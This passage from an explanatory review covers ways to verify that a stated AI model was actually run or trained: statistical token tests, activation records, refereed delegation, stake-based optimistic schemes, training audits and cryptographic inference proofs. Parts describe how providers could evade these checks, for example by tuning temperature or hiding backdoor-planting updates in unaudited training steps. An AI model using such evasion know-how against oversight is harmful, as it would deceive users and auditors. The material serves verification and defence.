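Here, a is the token the auditor would have picked and c is the company's token. ℓ is a token's logit, g is its noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. If both pick the same token, the gap is zero. If the auditor's totals are 7.31 for one token and 7.30 for the other, rounding could easily have swapped their order, but rounding is very unlikely to explain a gap of 3. The method, Token-DiFR, caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

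One token is weak evidence, because quantized models often pick the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. To measure how well the average score separates honest from dishonest providers, Karvonen and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random batch of tokens from a dishonest provider scores higher than one from an honest provider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words.

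That figure is too optimistic for an auditor who must almost never make a false accusation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report a stricter AUC, which counts only cut-offs that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The table gives both AUCs for the 4-bit model and for a subtler shortcut, in which the provider compresses the model's cache (its working memory of the conversation) to 8 bits.

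| Tokens checked | 4-bit model, AUC | 4-bit model, strict AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

To run the test, the auditor needs the weights, the prompt, the answer, the seed, and the sampling settings and code. Outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are secret, but the owner can use it to look for faults in its own service. At a temperature of zero, sampling adds no noise, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. But a dishonest company could notice requests made at temperature zero and use the proper model only for them.

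Without the seed, an auditor of ordinary traffic can only check whether the answers are about as predictable as they should be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its answers were as predictable on average as the original model's. Detection by that check fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

A provider that shares more information can make checking much faster. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In Activation-DiFR, the provider compresses the activations for each token into a few numbers and sends them with the answer. The auditor does the same calculation and measures the distance between the two sets. The method doesn't need a shared sampling seed. With two tokens from the 4-bit Qwen model, the AUC was 0.9997, and the strict version was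 0.985.

TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues (2025), records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the network's last layer. It uses one cut-off for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues say is too loose to catch quantization. When they fitted a separate cut-off for each case, TOPLOC did detect quantization, but its records were usually larger than those of Activation-DiFR. To detect the 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with a strict AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed 0.625 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 0.312. Karvonen and colleagues designed Activation-DiFR, so an independent test would be useful.

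Both kinds of activation record show that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write the answer itself, run the promised model over it and send the resulting activations. This would save no computing, so it would not appeal to a company that only wants to cut costs. It might appeal to a company that wants to slant the answers, and an auditor needs the seed to catch that.

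### Testing a chaotic simulation against an ensemble

Because climate models are chaotic, two honest runs soon show quite different weather, so comparing them day by day doesn't reveal whether either is wrong. Climate scientists used to compare versions of a model by simulating several centuries with each, typically 400 years, and having experts study the output. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker et al., 2015) proposed a statistical alternative that checks whether a new run could plausibly belong to a large set, or ensemble, of runs from a version that scientists already accept.

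A later form of the test needs only a few hours of simulated time. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, adapt it to another atmospheric model, MPAS-A, as follows:

1. Run the accepted version 200 times for 12 time steps, or about two and a half hours of simulated time. Change the starting temperatures by a minute amount each time, on the order of 10^−14.
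2. Drop outputs that never change or that duplicate others, and average each of the rest over the whole globe.
3. Convert the averages into principal components, which are combinations of variables that are uncorrelated with one another. This helps to catch odd combinations, such as heavy rain without clouds, even if each value is normal by itself.
4. Run the new version three times and compute the same components.
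5. Fail the new version if at least three components each lie more than two standard deviations from the accepted average in two or more of the three runs.

The last rule keeps false alarms rare. A normally distributed value lies more than two standard deviations from its average with probability r = 0.0455. The chance that one component does so in at least two of three runs is

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

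MPAS-A has 26 components, and three or more of them fail by chance about 0.05% of the time. The current Community Earth System Model (CESM) needs 130 components, and the same rule would wrongly fail it about 4.5% of the time. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore widen the limit for CESM to 2.24 standard deviations. In practice, roughly 0.5% of tests give false alarms for both models, because even a large ensemble gives only an estimate of the true spread.

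*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes how the US National Center for Atmospheric Research used the test when it moved CESM from its Yellowstone supercomputer to the newer Cheyenne. When Price-Broncucia and colleagues tried MPAS-A on Cheyenne's successor, Derecho, it failed the test in 88% of trials under the default settings. The cause was an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Switching that instruction off cut the failure rate to 0.1%. Rounding once should be more accurate than rounding twice, so the version that failed may well be the better one. The test shows only that two versions differ, not why. Milroy and colleagues describe a failed comparison between two supercomputers that took many specialists several months to explain.

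The ensemble test is most useful for mistakes that look like rounding differences. Price-Broncucia and colleagues rewrote a few lines of MPAS-A twice, once correctly and once with an off-by-one error. After six simulated hours, horizontal wind typically differed from the original by 0.12430 in the correct rewrite and 0.12436 in the faulty one, so comparing these numbers would hardly help a programmer find the faulty version. The correct rewrite failed the ensemble test in 0.22% of trials, and the faulty one failed in all of them.

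*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) combines this approach with checks of individual steps. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to translate NICAM, a Japanese climate model, from Fortran into C++. They checked each translated routine against the original, generally to within one part in 10^13, then used a simpler ensemble test to compare 100 runs of each version and found them statistically consistent. Before the ensemble test, a short run of the whole model exposed an error that the tests of individual routines had missed. The new code lacked a step that calculates the surface temperature at the start, and those tests had taken that temperature from the old model's files. IBM's endorsers could miss the same kind of error, because they too start from a state that someone else gives them.

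The ensemble test averages over the globe, so it can miss a change that warms one region and cools another. Price-Broncucia and colleagues report that this happened with an ocean model. In *HECT*, Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020) propose training a classifier to tell old runs from new ones using full maps instead of global averages, but they report no results.

A more basic limit is that the test cannot judge a deliberate change to the physics, because a new physical process is supposed to change the results. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* that the test suits changes that should not affect the scientific conclusions, such as a new compiler. If the Kenyan malaria modellers corrected their settings for indoor spraying, a test of this kind would probably fail the new model whether the correction was right or wrong.

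### Choosing the tolerance

A wider tolerance reduces false accusations against honest provers but leaves more room for shortcuts. Karvonen and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-30B-A3B. One honest setup, which used different software from the others, had an average gap of 0.06, while the 4-bit model's was 0.05. Any cut-off on the average that accepted the honest setup would also have accepted the 4-bit model, so they left that setup out of their main comparison. Even then, the variation between two types of GPU hid a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. An auditor can therefore use a much narrower tolerance if the prover discloses its exact setup.

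Large numerical differences can occur without cheating. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two had scores consistent with what they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor who treated every high score as fraud would have accused both companies unfairly. Agreeing on the prompt format beforehand would remove this source of error without widening the tolerance.

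As with IBM's endorsers, a prover who knows the tolerance can cheat up to its limit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could set the limit by measuring the gap caused by a small, acceptable change, such as the 8-bit cache. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was about 0.01 for the 8-bit cache and 0.04 for the 4-bit model. A company could then use the 4-bit model for roughly a quarter of its output and still have an average near the limit. Scoring long answers one at a time would make this harder, since each answer from the 4-bit model would stand out.

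## Resolving disputes when at least one party is honest

Comparing two volunteers' results, as malariacontrol.net did, can expose a disagreement but not settle it. Refereed delegation can settle it if at least one party is honest. A client gives the same job to several parties, and when they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

### Finding the first disagreement

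*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a referee can resolve a dispute between servers over the result of any program that a computer can run efficiently. Suppose two servers run the same program on the same input, and each records the contents of its memory after every step. If they start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where they diverge. If the program is deterministic, the state they agreed on just before that step has only one correct successor, so at least one server has it wrong. The referee only has to recompute that step.

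The referee can find a step where the two servers diverge without reading through the whole computation. It asks both servers for a hash of their state at the halfway point. If the hashes differ, the first disagreement lies in the first half, and if they match, one lies in the second half. The referee then repeats the question on that half. Each question halves the range, so a computation with a billion steps takes about 30 questions. To check the step it finds, the referee needs only the few values that one processor instruction uses, not the whole memory. If the hashes are Merkle roots, a server can send those values with proof that they belong to the agreed state.

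A cheating server can also lie about the halfway state, but that only changes the step at which the two servers first disagree. At some step it must still claim a wrong result from a state that both servers accept, whereas every step of an honest server will pass when checked.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers. Their journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a method that needs only one round of messages but covers fewer kinds of computation.

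Unlike IBM's endorsers, the referee doesn't need the model to be smooth. A malaria simulation in which a tiny difference decides whether someone falls ill is no harder to referee than any other, as long as honest servers produce identical bits.

### Narrowing a training run to one operation

Searching instruction by instruction does not suit neural networks, because their states can take up many gigabytes and the chips that run them do thousands of operations at once. Verde, a system Arun and colleagues designed for the company Gensyn, first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it.

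Suppose two trainers have each trained a model for 8,000 steps and report different final weights. With 20 checkpoints per level, the first phase has three rounds:

1. During training, each trainer saves and hashes a checkpoint every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists of 20 hashes and finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The trainers rerun those 400 steps from the last checkpoint they agree on and hash their state every 20 steps. The dispute is now down to 20 steps.
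3. The trainers rerun the 20 steps and hash their state after each one, and the referee finds the step where they diverge.

Each trainer has rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the work. Halving the range each time would have taken 13 rounds. With 100 checkpoints per level, two rounds are enough and the trainers rerun only 1% of the steps, but they must store more. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters at 32 bits each, 20 copies of the weights take 640 gigabytes and 100 copies take 3.2 terabytes. Arun and colleagues give similar estimates, which also count only the weights. A trainer who uses Adam, a common training method, also needs its running averages to restart from a checkpoint. These take up twice as much space as the weights, which brings the totals to about 1.9 and 9.6 terabytes.

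Hashing one checkpoint of this model takes around 15 seconds, and hashing 20 takes five minutes. Hashing all 8,000 states would take 33 hours, so the trainers hash every state only in the short stretch under dispute.

In the second phase, the trainers break the disputed step into operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, they record what it does, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first record that differs between the trainers. Each checkpoint hash from the first phase is the Merkle root of these records, so a trainer can't swap in different records later.

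The referee's next step depends on how the two records differ. If they describe different operations or connections, the referee checks the model's design, which the client specified. If they differ on an input, the referee traces it to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose record both trainers accept. The referee has to compute something only when the inputs match but the outputs differ, and then only a single operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Even the largest operation in most language models splits into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory, so a ministry could act as referee using a laptop.

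The trainers need much more computing. Two of them do the same job, which at least doubles the computing, and they must use slower routines that produce identical bits on different chips. Based on the overheads that Arun and colleagues measured for a one-billion-parameter Llama, two trainers would together use about 3.3 times as much computing as an ordinary run on an A100 chip, and about 9.5 times as much on the older T4. This fits their overall estimate of less than a tenfold increase. They estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation.

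The guarantee disappears if every trainer is dishonest. If two trainers give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee accepts it without checking anything. If they give different wrong answers, the referee shows that one is wrong and accepts the other. Adding trainers helps only if they are independent, and Arun and colleagues warn about trainers who rent from the same data centre.

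*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to the blockchain project Cartesi, describes another attack, in which a saboteur submits the correct result and then loses the dispute on purpose. If the referee treats everyone with the same result as one party, as Arun and colleagues do for simplicity, the honest trainers could lose too. To prevent this, each party can commit at the outset to a Merkle tree of all its intermediate states. Anyone with the same tree can then defend the result, and nobody can give false answers while claiming to defend it. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a tree of this kind over all the training steps, so the version in use may already have this protection. The company uses Verde in Judge, its system for AI judgements that others can verify, and tells users that Verde shows whether the stated model produced an output, not whether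 the output is correct.

### Choosing the better of two models

A similar search can help a client find out which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, the researcher may have to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope. Two provers with more resources offer to help. They might be the models' developers, each promoting their own. The method assumes that at least one prover follows the rules.

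The researcher can ignore every protein on which the models agree, since those can't favour either model. For each protein in a random sample of the others, both provers report what they claim is the true answer. If all their reports match, the researcher accepts them, because one prover is honest. If any differ, the researcher needs to test only one disputed protein by experiment, however many there are. The result shows which prover gave a false answer, and the researcher uses the other's reports for the whole sample.

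Drawing the sample is harder, because the models may disagree on only a handful of proteins out of trillions and a dishonest prover could offer a biased selection. So one prover states how many disagreements are in the whole list of proteins and in each half of it. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the other prover says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until one protein is left, and the researcher checks whether the models disagree on it. Because the counts can be checked this way, the researcher can ask for, say, the 37th disagreement on the list and confirm that the provers returned the right one.

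When a prediction is simply right or wrong, the method guarantees, except with a small probability that the researcher chooses, that

error of the chosen model ≤ (1 + ε) × error of the better model

With ε = 0.1, if the better model is wrong about 10 proteins in a million, the chosen one is wrong about at most 11. The required sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε². When some errors are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε, so the researcher could end up with a model three times as inaccurate as the alternative.

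The researcher runs only one experiment, but the provers need more because they must know the true answer for every protein in the sample. In the worst case, they must also compare the models on every possible input, and 100 yes-or-no features give about 10^30 inputs. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no general method with this kind of guarantee can avoid such exponential growth, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as most computer scientists think. The provers can work much faster if each model depends on only a few known features, or if the researcher accepts a small fixed amount of extra error.

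The method would be hard to apply to malaria models. A field trial of nets and spraying takes years and its results are uncertain, so one trial might not show which prover was right.

### Accepting results unless someone objects

Refereed delegation pays at least two parties for every job, whereas optimistic schemes pay one and accept its result unless someone challenges it within a set period. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) is an optimistic scheme for running models on behalf of blockchain users. The prover posts a result and puts down a stake, a deposit that it loses if the result is found to be false. Verifiers, who also put down stakes, can recompute the result and challenge it. The two sides then find the first of the model's operations on which they disagree, and the first processor instruction within that operation on which they disagree. A program on the blockchain recomputes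 that instruction and determines which side loses its stake.

opML avoids rounding disputes by using arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. *TAO* (2025) keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic and gives each operation its own tolerance. If the theoretical limits on rounding error are too loose to settle the disputed operation, a committee votes on it, so the result may again depend on an honest majority.

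In opML, one honest verifier is enough. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten verifiers has a 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%. This assumes the ten are independent, and if one person runs all ten accounts, the chance falls to 50%.

The main drawback is the wait. *Fortytwo* (2025), which presents a rival scheme, says the challenge period is typically seven days. A ministry planning next year's net deliveries could wait that long, but a hospital using a model to triage patients could not. An attacker can also prolong the wait by making many false claims. According to *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, Cartesi's own design eliminates half of the false claims in each round, but a round takes about a week. A competing design from Arbitrum, another blockchain project, limits the total delay by running all the disputes at once, but a rich attacker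 could then start more disputes than an honest party can afford to fight.

How large should the stake be? Suppose a client pays R for a job that costs c to compute, holds a stake S, and checks the result with probability p. Assume that a check always exposes a false result, that honest work always passes, and that inventing a result costs nothing. An honest prover earns R − c. A cheat keeps the payment with probability 1 − p and loses the stake with probability p, so honesty pays at least as well if

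R − c ≥ (1 − p)R − pS

which simplifies to

p(R + S) ≥ c

Suppose a ministry pays an institute $1,000 for 1,000 malaria simulations that cost $600 to run, and rechecks one job in 20. The payment plus the stake (R + S) must then be at least $600/0.05 = $12,000, so the stake must be at least $11,000, or 11 times the payment. If the ministry rechecked half of all jobs, a $200 stake would be enough.

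The condition is harder to meet if the prover has something else to gain. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes this gain in a fuller version of the formula. If false results would earn a net manufacturer an extra $1 million in sales, the ministry in the example would need a stake of about $19 million. The ministry would do much better to recheck 50 random simulations from every job, which is the same amount of work on average. A manufacturer that had to falsify 100 of the 1,000 simulations to change the outcome would then escape detection only about 0.5% of the time, and a stake of around $4,200 would be enough.

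### Why verifiers stop checking

In an optimistic scheme, nobody is required to check results. Suppose rechecking a job costs a verifier $600, and anyone who exposes a false result receives the institute's $11,000 stake. Checking then pays only if more than about 5.5% of results are false. If the stake deters all cheating, a verifier loses $600 on every check and will eventually stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Economists and computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma.

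*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) and *It Takes Two* (2024) both prove that rewards and penalties of this kind cannot produce a stable outcome in which the prover is always honest and the verifiers always check. An outcome is stable if no one could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In the version that Conway and colleagues analyse, the stable outcome is for the prover to cheat sometimes and the verifier to check sometimes.

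The dilemma is worst for verifiers whose only reason to check is the reward. If a false result would cost the ministry $1 million in wasted spraying, the ministry would gain from checking even if only one result in 1,000 were false. A client that relies on others to check its results should therefore look for verifiers who would be harmed by a mistake.

Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge", which penalises verifiers who skip the computation. The prover first publishes only a hash that conceals the result. Each verifier computes the result and hashes it together with its own blockchain address. If this hash falls below a threshold, the verifier has to respond or pay a penalty. A verifier who skipped the computation can't tell whether it needs to respond. If the chance of having to respond is t and the penalty is G, checking is worthwhile whenever tG is greater than the cost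 of checking, even if nobody ever cheats.

They estimate that the challenge would add $0.002 to a language model request that costs $0.001 to compute. They call this very low, although it is twice the cost of the request. Every verifier now also repeats every computation, which adds even more. With ten verifiers, the scheme uses 11 times as much computing as the prover alone, so it no longer uses less than refereed delegation with two parties. Verifiers could also avoid the work by sharing one answer.

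Another possibility is to plant false results and reward whoever finds them. In the malaria example, with a reward of $11,000, about one job in 18 would have to be a plant for the expected reward per job to cover the $600 cost of a check. *It Takes Two* suggests paying verifiers according to how their reports compare with one another. But when cheating is very rare, diligent and lazy verifiers will both report "correct" almost every time, so the payments have to depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. A client can also hire verifiers for a fee and choose at random what they check. In every case, someone has to pay for checks that usually find nothing.

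### Checking training from saved checkpoints

Several methods check a training run without repeating all of it. In Proof-of-Learning, from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used at each step. A verifier reruns the segments where the weights changed most and accepts the record if the results are close enough. Later researchers defeated the method by forging records that passed. Proof-of-Training-Data, from 2023, uses the fact that models tend to briefly memorise examples they have just seen, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the trainer claims to have used. Gensyn points out that both methods can miss small changes to the data, such as a few examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input).

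*PoLO* (2025) verifies training without rerunning it. The trainer hides a watermark in each saved version of the model, with each watermark derived from the previous version. The verifier checks the chain of watermarks and the model's accuracy, so forging training records doesn't help a dishonest trainer. But as Su and colleagues say of watermarks in general, a trainer can keep them intact while skipping work or changing how the model trains.

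Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, reruns parts of the training, as Proof-of-Learning does, but uses a more sensitive comparison. After the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, a committee picks random intervals of the training and reruns each one. It then compares the gradients at its own endpoint with those at the trainer's. Gradients show how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. Proof-of-Learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance, which can hide a large change in a few of them. OVIG checks the whole spread of gradient differences against limits that Su and colleagues measured on ten types of GPU and then tripled for safety.

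Su and colleagues tested both comparisons with an attack that pushed a Qwen model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as it could without failing the check. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded every time against their version of Proof-of-Learning and never against OVIG. Honest work rarely failed. They put the extra computing at 14.3% when a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals, which seems low if each member reruns all of those intervals. The trainer would need to deposit about $493, or $2,436 if the committee checked only 1%.

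These results apply only to the intervals the committee opens. In another experiment, Su and colleagues altered an image classifier's updates in 100 of 10,000 training steps for each of ten targets and changed its answer every time. Its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. If a trainer packed such changes into one interval, a 5% audit would miss them 95% of the time. The deposit might deter a trainer who only wants to save money, but perhaps not one who wants a backdoor in a bank's model. OVIG also needs most of the committee to be honest.

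In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the checking onto the trainer's own machine. A companion program records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, and reruns 1% of the steps during training. Outsiders can then verify the record without doing any training, and can check whether a particular text, such as an exam question, was in the recorded data. For a model with two billion parameters, the program added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

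A trainer who uses undeclared data in 300 steps has about a 95% chance of being caught, but the chance is only 1% if they do so in a single step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of the amounts of data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the altered data evenly over the run, and a trainer who concentrated it in a few steps would be harder to catch. The trainer also controls the companion program, so Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make tampering difficult and assume that the trainer cannot get around this. Their design would also allow a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which would remove that assumption but run more slowly.

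## Proving cryptographically that a stated model was run

With a cryptographic proof, the provider sends a file along with the model's answer, and anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer. This doesn't require at least one honest party, as refereed delegation does, or a trainer who is unable to tamper with the checking program, as Liu and Sharma's method does. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two problems that such proofs could solve: a routing service might secretly send a user's question to a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply on its way to the user. Token-DiFR could also expose a cheaper model, but only to an auditor who has the weights of the real one.

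### Turning a network into equations

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, which fixes the model before it receives any queries. For each answer, the provider must then show that running the model with the committed weights on the prompt produces that answer.

To prove that it ran a stated model, the prover writes the computation as a long list of equations. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a programmer can express any computation as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 5 gives the equation 3 × 4 + (−2) × 5 = 2. Many networks then apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Such functions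 are awkward to build from sums and products, so the prover shows that the input and output, here 2 and 2, appear together in a public table.

Solberg (2026) presents *Sable*, a system for proving the answers of open-weight language models. Solberg estimates that passing 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters involves about 600 billion recorded numbers and 700 billion table lookups.

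Working with remainders could let a prover cheat. If p were 7, then 3 × 5 would leave a remainder of 1, and the prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Solberg therefore proves a limit on every quantity so that none reaches p, which in Sable is 2,130,706,433. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 537 million, so it stays below p.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a matrix product can take much less work than computing it. Suppose a provider has to multiply these two matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

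A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the provider reports C = [19 22; 43 51]. Once the provider has committed to C, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes:

Br = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 51 × 2) = (63, 145)

If C were the true product, the last two results would match whatever r was. They differ, so C is false.

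The verifier would have missed this error only if the second random number had been 0. A provider could try to make two errors cancel, for instance by reporting 44 and 49 in the bottom row, but that would work only if the two random numbers were equal. In general, when the verifier draws each number at random from 0 to p − 1, a false product passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion with Sable's prime. A provider that knew r in advance could easily choose errors that cancel, so it has to commit before learning r.

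For 2 × 2 matrices, the check takes more work than the multiplication, 12 products of numbers instead of 8. But multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ products, while the check takes only 3n². For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the multiplication takes about 69 billion products and the check about 50 million, more than 1,300 times fewer. The arithmetic must be exact, because floating-point rounding errors would usually make a correct product fail the check.

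Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, and a customer doesn't have the model's weights. Proof systems use a related check that reduces the product to one number. For the same matrices, combining the rows of A using the random multipliers −1 and 2 gives (5, 6), and combining the columns of B using −2 and 3 gives (8, 10). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. Combining the rows and columns of the true product with the same multipliers also gives 100, while the false C gives 106.

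*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to prove the scores of reward models, which rate other models' answers. With large matrices, the sum has thousands of terms instead of two. A procedure called sumcheck shrinks it in rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial and receives a new random number. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. This leaves one claim about A and one about B, which the prover proves using its commitments. The prover can then work backwards through the network, from the answer to the prompt, because each layer's input is the previous layer's output.

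With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the prover and verifier can each derive the random numbers by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so nobody has to be online to send them. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the numbers it contains, so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what is being proved. Sable's proofs lack this protection, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model.

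### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM could prove in just under 15 minutes that an answer came from a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Solberg. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster, although zkLLM hides the weights. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving this example costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is 135 megabytes, which would be inconvenient to send with every reply.

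FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, hides the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but the provider can use the same commitment for about 16 million requests.

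FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93 times, and specifies that the comparison is with the time the model takes to process a prompt. A provider without enough GPU time to prove every answer could commit to all of them and then prove a random sample. At a ratio of 72, proving 1% of requests would add about 72% to the GPU time spent processing prompts.

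The computation required also depends on how much of the reply a proof covers. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shorter reply still passes. Sable covers every generated token, the random choices between tokens and the rule for when to stop.

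A start-up called Attestable published faster results in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on one H100, with proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes that take less than a second to check. Its case study uses Google's Gemma 4 31B. The company calls these alpha results, and noze notes that the company gives neither the total proving time nor the memory required.

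Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving one answer. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite ZkAudit, a system that can prove the training of an image classifier and a recommendation model, but frontier language models are far larger. At Sable's speed, proving only the forward passes for training a 32-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take one GPU about 700 years. Including the backward passes, which work out how to change the weights, would roughly triple that. With 10,000 GPUs, the whole proof would take about 11 weeks, but many models are trained on much more text, and the provider would also have to commit to new weights after every training step.

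Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are interested in such proofs because many rules for frontier AI apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and regulators have to rely on companies to report that amount truthfully. They propose proving the training in its original floating-point arithmetic, which most existing systems can't do even for a single answer from a model.

### The model in the proof may not be the one that answered

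Companies normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, but most proof systems need whole numbers. The proof systems' developers therefore make an integer copy of the model, called a surrogate, and prove what the surrogate does. Its answers can differ from the original model's.

Solberg compared Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The two disagreed on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. If disagreements were independent, the two models would produce the same 20-token answer about 5% of the time. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy disagrees with its original less often, at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

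A copy can word its answers differently from the original without giving worse ones. Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. A provider could therefore serve the copy itself, as Solberg recommends, and the proof would then apply to the model the customer used. But the provider would have to give up its usual serving software, and anyone who had tested the original would need to test the copy too.

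If the provider serves the original and proves the copy, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. This would annoy customers, and Song argues it would also be a security problem, because whether the copy agrees with the original depends on the hidden numbers inside the model. An attacker could send many prompts, note which ones produce no proof, and gradually learn something about those numbers.

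### Spot-checking the original computation

FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to prove answers from the original floating-point model. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights in the format it actually uses, its hidden prompts, its rule for choosing tokens, and the largest rounding error that each type of operation may produce.
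2. It answers requests with its normal software, which also records the inputs and outputs of the operations.
3. Once the answer is complete, a separate program commits to this record. A hash of the commitments determines which operations and tokens to check.
4. For each chosen operation, the prover recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and proves that the recorded output is within the allowed rounding error.

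Like IBM's endorsers, the prover starts each check from the recorded state, so rounding errors from earlier operations don't build up and the tolerance can be narrow. Song tested the tolerances on five models. Honest computation passed every check, across 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and related operations and nearly two million rows of other calculations.

How many operations does the prover have to check? As with the malaria runs, k random checks all miss a bad fraction σ with probability (1 − σ)^k. But a provider that dislikes the sample can change a random number in its commitment, get a new sample and try again. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the total chance of success to be at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion:

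2^64 × (1 − σ)^k ≤ 2^−40

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

k ≥ 104 / log₂(1/(1 − σ))

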